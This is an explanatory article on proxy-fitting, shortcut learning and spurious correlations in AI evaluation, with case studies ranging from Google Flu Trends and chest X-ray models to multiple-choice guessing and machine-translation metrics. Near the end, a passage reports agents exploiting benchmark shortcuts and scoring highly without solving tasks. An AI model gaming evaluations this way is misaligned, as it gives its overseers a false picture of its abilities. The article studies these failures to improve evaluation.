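# Proxy-fitting and spurious correlations in AI evaluation tuned on past benchmark results

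## What a proxy is and how it differs from ordinary overfitting

Researchers judge AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks, or of questions within one, that evaluators use together. Each benchmark stands in for a target quantity, which is something its makers care about but cannot observe directly, such as the ability to fix real software bugs. The results from many models form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark or question.

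Evaluators can use a score matrix to build the next test. They may keep the questions that separated strong models from weak ones, or adjust a scoring formula until it reproduces known rankings. The questions or formula they choose may match past results for the wrong reason. A proxy signal is something measurable that correlated with the target quantity in the data used for the fit. Proxy-fitting means selecting or training something so that it tracks a proxy signal instead of the target quantity its makers intended.

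Suppose a laboratory wants a cheap substitute for an expensive test of software repair. It has the scores of fifty earlier models (the models whose results go into building an evaluation), and it finds that two hundred trivia questions rank them in almost exactly the right order, because larger models happened to know more trivia and also to write better code. Then a company releases a small model trained almost entirely on code, and the trivia test ranks it near the bottom. Nobody cheated, and the laboratory had no sign of the problem in the past scores.

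### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, is a well-documented case of the same kind from public health. It estimated the level of influenza in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from doctors on the share of visits for influenza-like illness and publishes them one to two weeks late. Google's estimates lagged by about a day.

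The method required no medical knowledge. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested how closely each one's weekly frequency had followed the CDC figures. Those figures gave them 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions, but covered only four flu seasons. The engineers then ranked the queries by fit and added them together one at a time, starting with the best. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009) reports that the top 45 together gave the closest match on data left out of the fitting, and that accuracy dropped steeply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added. "High school basketball" was also in the top hundred. Both topics are associated with winter in the United States, as flu is.

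Stopping at 45 kept searches about basketball and film awards out of the model, but much of what stayed in was only loosely about flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia accounted for 48% of the original list's search volume, antibiotics and related diseases such as strep throat for another 28%, and the symptoms of flu itself for 8%.

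Before the launch, the engineers checked for overfitting in the standard way. They kept one season's data out of the fitting and used it only for testing; such data are called held-out data. The estimates' average correlation with the CDC figures across the nine regions was 0.90 in the fitted years and 0.97 in the held-out season, where 1 would mean that the two series rose and fell in perfect proportion. Cook and colleagues wrote that this "suggested that we were not over-fitting".

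In the spring of 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, reached the United States. Cook and colleagues found that the national correlation between Google's estimates and doctors' reports fell from 0.906 in the years before the pandemic to 0.290 in the first wave, between March and August. It recovered to 0.916 in the second wave, though Google's estimates were still too low. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) added up how far flu-like visits rose above their normal baseline each week. For the first wave, the total was 10.3 percentage points in the doctors' reports and 0.3 in Google's original model. They also found that R², the share of variation that a prediction explains (zero means no better than guessing the average), was 0.91 in the period of fitting and 0.64 in later use.

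For the first wave alone, Olson and colleagues report a national R² of 0.91, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.290 reported by Cook and colleagues. The choice of weeks may explain the difference, since Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense press coverage. Both teams found that the model badly underestimated the outbreak.

The most telling evidence comes from single queries. Before the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all closely tracked the CDC figures. Cook and colleagues report that during the pandemic "symptoms of flu" still did, while the other two fell short. The earlier data gave no reason to prefer the first query. Cook and colleagues offer several explanations: fewer searches about complications, an outbreak that began in spring when people may search differently, and a change in how readily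 sick people went to a doctor. A change in doctor visits would have shifted the CDC figures themselves, since they count those visits and so are also a proxy for influenza.

Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the first months of the pandemic and about 160 queries, most of them containing the word "flu". The new version erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) recounts that by February 2013 the model's estimate of the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Winter can't explain errors that lasted through every season. Google had meanwhile changed its search page to suggest flu-related searches to users, and a change of this sort is a likelier cause.

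A 2019 study, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, calls the service's bad reputation "probably misplaced" because the most cited critique followed an anomalous season. This partly answers criticism based on the 2013 figures. It is a weaker defence for 2009, when the model missed an outbreak for the first time. That outbreak was also the first of a kind absent from the data used to fit the model.

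### Three sources of a correlation that will not last

A spurious correlation is one that results from chance, a common cause or how the data was selected. It may not hold in other data.

A signal is more likely to match past results by chance when there are many candidate signals and few past results. Suppose the true order of ability of ten models is known. A signal unrelated to ability has a 1 in 10! chance, or 1 in 3,628,800, of ranking them correctly. Among 50 million such signals, about 14 can be expected to rank all ten correctly, and they would look like perfect predictors to anyone who saw only those 14.

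A common cause produces a correlation that is perfectly real and still misleading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) imagines that longer answers tend to be better answers because informative answers are both long and good. Someone who then picks answers for their length gets longer answers and no gain in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write such a case as a pair of equations:

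metric = X + noise, goal = X + other noise

Here X is the shared cause, and the two noises are independent. If X has variance v and each noise has variance s, the correlation between metric and goal is v / (v + s). With v = 4 and s = 1, the correlation is 0.8, and the metric would look like a good measure of the goal. Among cases that differ little in X, say with v = 0.25, the correlation is 0.2, and where X is the same for all cases it is zero. The correlation falls because the cases differ less in X, even though the equations for the metric and the goal stay the same.

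The way data is selected can create correlations that don't exist outside the data set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A learned rule like this is a shortcut, a way to score well without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

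Google Flu Trends was vulnerable to all three. Its builders tested 50 million candidate search terms, winter brings both flu and many other things people look up, and the data used for fitting contained only seasonal outbreaks.

### What fresh data can expose

In everyday use, "overfitting" covers almost any model that did well on old data and badly on new data. The narrower term, overfitting to the sample, means fitting chance patterns in a finite data set. A second batch of data from the same source will have different chance patterns, so the model does worse on it, which is why held-out data reveal the problem.

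A proxy passes a test on new data from the same source because its correlation with the target quantity is a feature of that source. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. At least three rules sort the training pictures correctly: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also sort any new picture made in the same way. To tell which rule a model uses, a tester needs pictures that differ systematically from the old ones. Varying the sizes at random, for instance, makes the pixel count unreliable.

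A larger sample fixes ordinary overfitting because accidental patterns average out, but it doesn't fix proxy-fitting. For example, if new pictures have stars in the same corners as the old ones, adding them only strengthens the evidence that stars appear in those corners.

By this standard, the critics who called Google Flu Trends a case of overfitting were at most partly right. With 50 million search terms compared against 1,152 data points, some chance matches probably did get in. But the model did well on the held-out 2007–08 season, where it would have failed if it had mostly fitted accidents. That season came after the ones used for fitting, but it was another winter of ordinary flu, so a later date alone does not make data a good test of a proxy. The proxy was exposed by an outbreak in which the old relation between flu and bronchitis searches no longer held.

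With a score matrix, whether held-out data can expose a proxy depends on what the builder holds out. Fitting a test on half the questions and checking it on the other half uses new questions but the same models. If those models share a peculiarity, such as the link between trivia and coding in the example above, it will appear in both halves. Holding out a random tenth of the models is better but may still fail, because those models come from the same years and similar training methods as the rest. Separating a proxy from its target requires models or conditions in which one can change without the other.

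Two other failures can look similar on a leaderboard. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which can happen without anyone intending it. Deliberate gaming occurs when someone raises a score on purpose without improving the ability being tested.

| Failure | What happens | Result on fresh data from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the sample | The fit follows accidents of a finite data set | Worsens |
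| Proxy-fitting | The fit follows a signal that went along with the target quantity | Stays good while the correlation holds |
| Contamination | The model has met the test questions or answers in training | Score drops on questions it has not met |
| Deliberate gaming | Someone aims at the score instead of the ability | Depends on the trick |

If a scoring formula favours length, a developer can raise a model's score by making it write longer answers, and the gain carries over to every new question added. Making the model memorise answers raises its score only on the questions it has memorised. Length here is a proxy, which the developer is exploiting but which the formula's builder may have fitted in good faith.

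### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual name for that kind of exploitation. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Many people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a goal that people try to hit, not the target quantity.

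Steele (1999) states in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected, not spurious ones. In his example, sales of wedding rings predict births because they rise before weddings, and births follow some time after. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, the relation would break, because couples would marry without rings and have children regardless.

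Proxy-fitting can happen without anyone trying to game the measure. People who searched Google about a cough in 2009 were not trying to mislead it. Keeping a test secret therefore stops developers from aiming at it, but if the test is built on a proxy, it will give a new model from honest developers just as misleading a score as a public test would.

This contrast holds for the law as Goodhart and Strathern put it, but less well for the broad sense now common in AI research. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and only the adversarial kind requires another agent with its own goals. In the causal kind, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its relation to the goal. The extremal kind occurs when selection leads into a region where the old relation no longer holds. They note that a form of it occurs in statistics as out-of-sample prediction,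 which is very close to proxy-fitting. The regressional kind requires only a noisy measure. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, selecting the highest M also selects for high noise. When G and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected G of the chosen case is only half as far above average as its M.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) goes further and treats overfitting itself as an instance of the law. It starts from the same sum of goal and discrepancy, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, the relation reverses among the highest values of M, where a higher M goes with a lower G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) observes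 that the law had no formal statement until recent years, which helps explain why its boundaries remain so loose.

The episode behind Goodhart's law may have involved both processes. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a central-banking blog's unsigned repost of a first-person account that reads as Goodhart's own, describes how countries chose their monetary targets in the early 1970s. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable past relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen. The usual explanation is pressure from policy. But choosing the steadiest of several past relations also selects partly for luck, so the chosen relation should be expected to weaken more than the rest even if no one uses it to set policy.

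## Shortcuts in training data and in test questions

Training an AI model also selects by past results. The training program starts from arbitrary internal settings and adjusts them step by step to lower the model's average error on examples with known answers. It has no information about why a feature accompanies the right answer. Using any feature that predicts well in the examples lowers the error, so the model comes to depend on it, whether the feature is part of the target quantity or merely appeared alongside it.

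Suppose a model has to tell ducks from hens in photographs, with equal numbers of each. Ducks are usually on water and hens in farmyards, so the background matches the label in 95% of the images. The bird's shape matches the label in 90%, because some birds are half hidden or far away. Out of 1,000 images, a model that uses only the background gets 950 right, and one that uses only the shape gets 900.

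Using both cues doesn't help. If they fail independently, both are right in 855 images, only the background in 95, only the shape in 45, and neither in 5. The cues conflict in 140 images, and the background is right in 95 of those, so the best rule is to follow the background whenever they disagree, which gives the same 950 correct answers as using the background alone.

Most training programs penalise misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers, so shape is still useful. The best model under such a penalty weights each cue in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the shape. The shape raises or lowers the model's confidence, but the background always determines the answer because its weight is larger.

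On new images from the same source, the background-reader scores 95% and the shape-reader 90%, so a developer who trusts the test will keep the background-reader. On images from a place where both birds wander everywhere, the background is unrelated to the label. The background-reader and the model that uses both cues then fall to 50%, which is chance, while the shape-reader stays at 90%. The ranking can reverse even if most of the test images are of the usual kind. If a share q of the test images has an unrelated background, the background-reader scores 0.95 − 0.45q, which is below 0.90 when q exceeds one ninth.

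### Models that tie on held-out data

The proxy in this example scored better than the intended feature. When the two score about equally, the data don't determine which one a model will learn, and the result may depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, named this situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source.

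The researchers trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. They checked that the resulting models scored about the same on ordinary held-out data, then tested them on systematically altered data. In one experiment, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

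The average fell because pixelation destroys information, but the more important result is that the spread of scores became more than twenty times as wide. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of fifty copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about eleven points apart on pixelated ones. A developer who saw only the ordinary scores would have had little reason to think the copies differed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

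This experiment doesn't prove that the worst copies had learned a proxy, because a network can be sensitive to pixelation for other reasons.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

A proxy feature is an input that a model uses instead of the evidence its developers intended it to use, like the water behind the ducks. A proxy label is a training answer that stands in for what the developers wanted to predict. Medicine has well-documented cases of both.

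Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images as an external test.

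AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Combining images from the two hospitals inflated the 0.931 score. The same network scored 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the combined set because the hospital an image came from was itself a strong clue to pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Networks could also identify the hospital easily, and one trained to do so was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

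To check that this was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
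| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that scored lowest on images from its own hospitals did best in Indiana. A developer choosing among the five models by the usual held-out test would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. This reversal is much stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because hospitals differ in many ways and Indiana's figures are imprecise, with only 39 images showing pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also found a significant drop at outside hospitals in only three of their five main comparisons.

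Removing the cue would have been difficult. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and its style varies by hospital, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training on scans from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish inpatient scans from emergency scans, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand.

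Early COVID-19 detection systems are a more extreme case. Many learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The model lost half of its predictive performance when tested on a Spanish data set.

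The researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models tested only on positive cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so milder Spanish cases are unlikely to explain it. In one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, the researchers then swapped the left-right markers, which raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

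DeGrave and colleagues expected that collecting positive and negative images from one region would help, so they trained more models on the Spanish set, where both kinds came from the Valencia area. Those models also did well on their own data and poorly elsewhere. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, in different years.

An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from another hospital. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and pass. Zech and colleagues describe a clearer case, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at many hospitals and still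 miss the untreated patients it is supposed to find.

DeGrave and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Later work largely supports their view that the data are the main problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that the choice of network had limited impact, while better data had "a very sizable impact". He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data does not necessarily help, and that the problem extends beyond COVID-19.

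Researchers have since built tools to detect shortcuts in a data set before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for a particular cue, such as image sharpness. If a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, a diagnostic model could use that cue as a shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging for careful curation, although each classifier can rule out only the cue it tests for.

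### Cost in place of need

A model trained on a proxy label may use sensible evidence and predict the label accurately, but the label is the wrong thing to predict. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that programs for patients with complex medical needs have limited places, and the algorithm was supposed to find the people who would benefit most. It adds that developers often train such algorithms to predict future medical spending because medical need is hard to measure.

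In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm that predicted cost ranked Black patients too low. White patients had better access to care and were more likely to seek treatment, so they cost more than Black patients who were equally sick. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, the researchers estimated that correcting the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

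The algorithm was good at its stated task of predicting costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that it did so equally well for Black and White patients. It would probably have done well in a test at another hospital too, since that hospital would also have recorded costs. Proxy labels differ from proxy features here because new data with sound diagnoses can reveal that a model relies on metal markers, but no amount of new data will reveal the flaw in a model that predicts costs if the data also measure success by cost.

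A simple model shows how misleading such a test can be. Suppose that cost is the sum of need and access to care, and that the two are independent and vary equally:

cost = need + access

An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly has an R² of 1 on cost, and its scores correlate with need at 0.71. An algorithm that measures need perfectly and ignores access has a correlation of 1 with need but an R² of only 0.5 on cost. Anyone who compares the two on cost records will therefore choose the one that is worse at finding sick people. Giving an algorithm more information about access, such as a patient's insurance or distance from a clinic, would improve its test score but make it worse at finding sick people.

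*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that their findings might not hold for others. They later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

Choosing a better label systematically has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* took a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those in the health-cost data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The researchers compared how three labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) behaved for the two groups. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The method still depends on having a good label among the candidates. Even a count of chronic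 conditions partly reflects access to care, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

### Answering without the question

Benchmarks can contain the same kinds of shortcuts as training data. A simple way to look for them is a partial-input baseline, in which the tester withholds something a model should need, such as the question or the image, and measures how many answers the model still gets right. If the score is well above chance, the remaining material contains clues to the answers.

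In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model should not be able to answer without the premise. But *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which Gururangan and colleagues found that models could partly solve the task from the hypothesis alone, using word patterns and sentence length. For example, if people often use the word "nobody" when they write false hypotheses, a model can learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction. Gevers and colleagues add that newer models still use shortcuts, such as the number of words the two sentences share.

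Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because someone has to invent the wrong answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

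| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Accuracy from the choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, partly by raising the number of choices from four to ten. Its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong answers. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but accuracy from the choices alone, without the question, rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models make the problem worse. An automated system wrote both the questions and the choices for another test, an imitation of MMLU, and their model answered 61% of the questions correctly from the choices alone.

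Attempts to repair benchmarks have had mixed success. Other researchers had shown that a model could do well on the original TruthfulQA by finding the odd one out among four choices. The second version removed this shortcut by keeping only one wrong answer per question, but Chandak and colleagues still reached 83%. Other researchers also found that models could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without the question, and released a corrected subset called GoldenSwag. Models that were only prompted did worse on GoldenSwag without the question, as intended. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer without the question scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original, so the repair had left patterns that a model could learn through training.

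The 41% score on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone shows how much information the choices give away. It is a lower bound, since a better guesser might find more. It does not mean that 41% of a leading model's score is undeserved. Chandak and colleagues say that a model need not use such shortcuts when it can see the question. The small model that scored 41% had also been trained for this purpose on questions from the same benchmark. Without that training, it answered only 23% correctly from the choices, which is still above chance.

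Some guesses also show real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the choices are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the other items are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it correctly. *BenchMarker* treats only the odd-one-out guess as a serious flaw. To tell the two apart, it prompts three leading models from 2025 to answer from the choices alone, explain their reasoning and guess the missing question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question matches the real one.

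This is a useful correction to the simple baseline, which counts both kinds of success together. But it relies on the models' written reasoning, and a model may write down a plausible question after choosing its answer for some other reason. Inferring the question from the choices is also less convincing as evidence of ability on image benchmarks, because a model that does this may know the subject well but has not shown that it can interpret the picture. A score of 51% on MMMU-Pro without the image or the question is a serious problem for anyone using the benchmark to measure vision.

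Chandak and colleagues found evidence that the multiple-choice format affects real evaluations. They had models write their own answers, and used another language model to check each one against the correct answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they measured how well this method and ordinary multiple choice agreed with an exact check of each written answer, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and the written method scored 0.97. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the exact check, the model got credit for a problem it could not solve without the choices.

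Rankings also changed on the MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without choices, where some openly available models fell considerably and several commercial chat models rose. Shortcuts can't explain all of this, because having the choices also helps in legitimate ways. The researchers saw models try again when their answer wasn't on the list, as a student would. The comparison shows that multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to how well models answer open questions, but not how much of the gap comes from guessing.

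### Shortcuts that no model uses yet

Shashwat Goel, one of the two lead authors on the multiple-choice study, argues that guessable answers matter even if leading models currently read the questions and answer them properly. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post under the name shash42, he writes that a successful benchmark becomes a measure of progress, and developers then try to raise their scores on it. Sooner or later, he argues, they or their training methods will find the easiest way to do that, whether or not it involves the ability in the benchmark's name. He says he often hears the objection that guessable answers may not matter if models don't rely on guessing, and he accepts it as reasonable for someone who only wants to know how models perform on the day a benchmark comes out.

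A shortcut can also distort comparisons when only some models use it. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a ten-choice test and guesses the rest at random. It will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 55%. If it can instead get 41% of the remaining questions right from the choices, as the trained model did on MMLU-Pro, it will score 70.5%. A rival that knows 65% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 68.5% and rank below it. Readers would wrongly conclude that the first model knows more, and perhaps that its training method works better.

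Goel advises benchmark makers to imagine a model trained on many similar questions until it scores 90%, and to ask what that model still couldn't do. He applies this test to PostTrainBench, which is meant to measure progress towards AI systems that can improve themselves. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) gets ten hours, one high-end processor and web access to train small language models, with one to four billion parameters, to do better on a set of tasks.

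Goel argues that ten hours on one processor is very little time for an agent to train the small model by letting it practise and rewarding its successes. Some of the tasks, such as health advice and writing, also need another AI model to grade the practice answers, and the processor has hardly any room to run one alongside. It is much easier to download worked answers that a stronger model has already produced and train the small model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Goel reports that the two best agents at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most of their runs. He concludes that much of the score depends on finding the most recent strong model whose answers are available to copy.

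Copying a stronger model is a legitimate and common way to train a small one, so a high score reflects a useful skill. It is much weaker evidence of self-improvement, because a laboratory with the most capable model has no stronger one to copy. The score could also rise without any improvement in the agents if someone published better answers for them to find. Goel gives no figures for how much of the score comes from choosing the right model to copy. Running the same agents with and without access to such answers would show how much.

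Agents have also scored highly on benchmarks without solving the tasks in them. This supports Goel's prediction that optimisation will find shortcuts, but doesn't show that it will find all of them. People are unlikely to exploit a shortcut that takes more effort than the real task, and a shortcut that raises all scores equally doesn't change the ranking. The choice-only shortcuts are more worrying on both counts, because a model with only four billion parameters could learn them, and nothing ensures that competing models will use them to the same extent.

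## Automatic metrics and judges fitted to past human ratings

Unlike multiple-choice tests, translations, summaries and chatbot answers have no answer key, and paying people to rate them is slow and expensive. Developers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score each output. To validate a metric, researchers use it to score systems that people have already rated, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. If they are comparing several metrics, they keep the one that correlates best with the human ratings.

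Suppose people have rated six chatbots, and the better ones wrote longer answers, averaging 100, 150, 220, 260, 340 and 400 words from worst to best. Researchers compare two metrics by their rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. A metric that checks facts puts two neighbouring chatbots in the wrong order and has a correlation of 0.94. A word count has a correlation of 1, so the researchers keep the word count. Then a seventh chatbot appears that is better than all the others and averages 120 words. The word count ranks it second from last, and its correlation over the seven chatbots falls to 0.46. If the fact-checking metric ranks the new chatbot first, its correlation rises to 0.96.

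A model trained to imitate human ratings, or a language model told to pick the better of two answers, may give weight to length, headings or bullet points without anyone intending it. Doing so raises its agreement with people as long as good systems' answers have these features.

### Outlying systems in machine translation

The Conference on Machine Translation has compared metrics with human ratings every year since 2007 to validate them. In 2019, raters scored the adequacy of each translation from 0 to 100. For each metric, the organisers then correlated the systems' scores with their average ratings. Correlations above 0.8 were normal for metrics that compare the output with a human translation. The best known of these is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the two share and penalises output that is too short.

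Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that one or two very bad systems could produce much of that agreement. Some arithmetic makes the reason clear. Take N systems, of which all but one have metric scores unrelated to their human ratings, and let the last one be D standard deviations worse than the rest on both. The correlation over all of them is then about

r = D² / (D² + N)

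With N = 20 and D = 10, the correlation is 0.83, even though the metric can identify only the one very bad system and is useless for choosing among the other nineteen.

To find extreme systems, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human rating lay from the median rating, then divided that distance by 1.483 times the median distance. They removed any system whose result exceeded 2.5. They used medians because extreme systems distort averages and standard deviations.

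| Language pair | Metric | Systems, before and after | Correlation with all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 22, 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

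YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a human translation, did not correlate with human judgement among the twenty English–German systems that were not outliers. BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric, until the two outliers were removed.

The effect is not universal, as the Lithuanian figures show, and it can be reversed. Most metrics scored the Gujarati outlier too high, so removing it made them look better by hiding a real mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the figure with outliers removed.

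The conference's organisers had found in 2019 that for some language pairs the correlation between metrics and human ratings fell towards zero, or below it, when they kept only the best four systems. To test whether metrics get worse as systems improve, Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four systems from the worst to the best. They found that the correlation was unstable at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four. Samples of four systems are too small to show whether metrics are worse for strong systems.

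BLEU's longer history is better evidence that a metric's agreement with human ratings depends on which systems people are building. The formula has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings varied from year to year. It was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based translators, which choose different words from a human reference, tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few teams still entered rule-based systems, and people mostly rated the statistical ones higher. Among the neural systems that followed, BLEU and most other metrics agreed well with human ratings. Validating BLEU only on statistical systems would not have revealed its problems with rule-based ones.

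### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model to judge chatbots. AlpacaEval, an early and popular example, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each one. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

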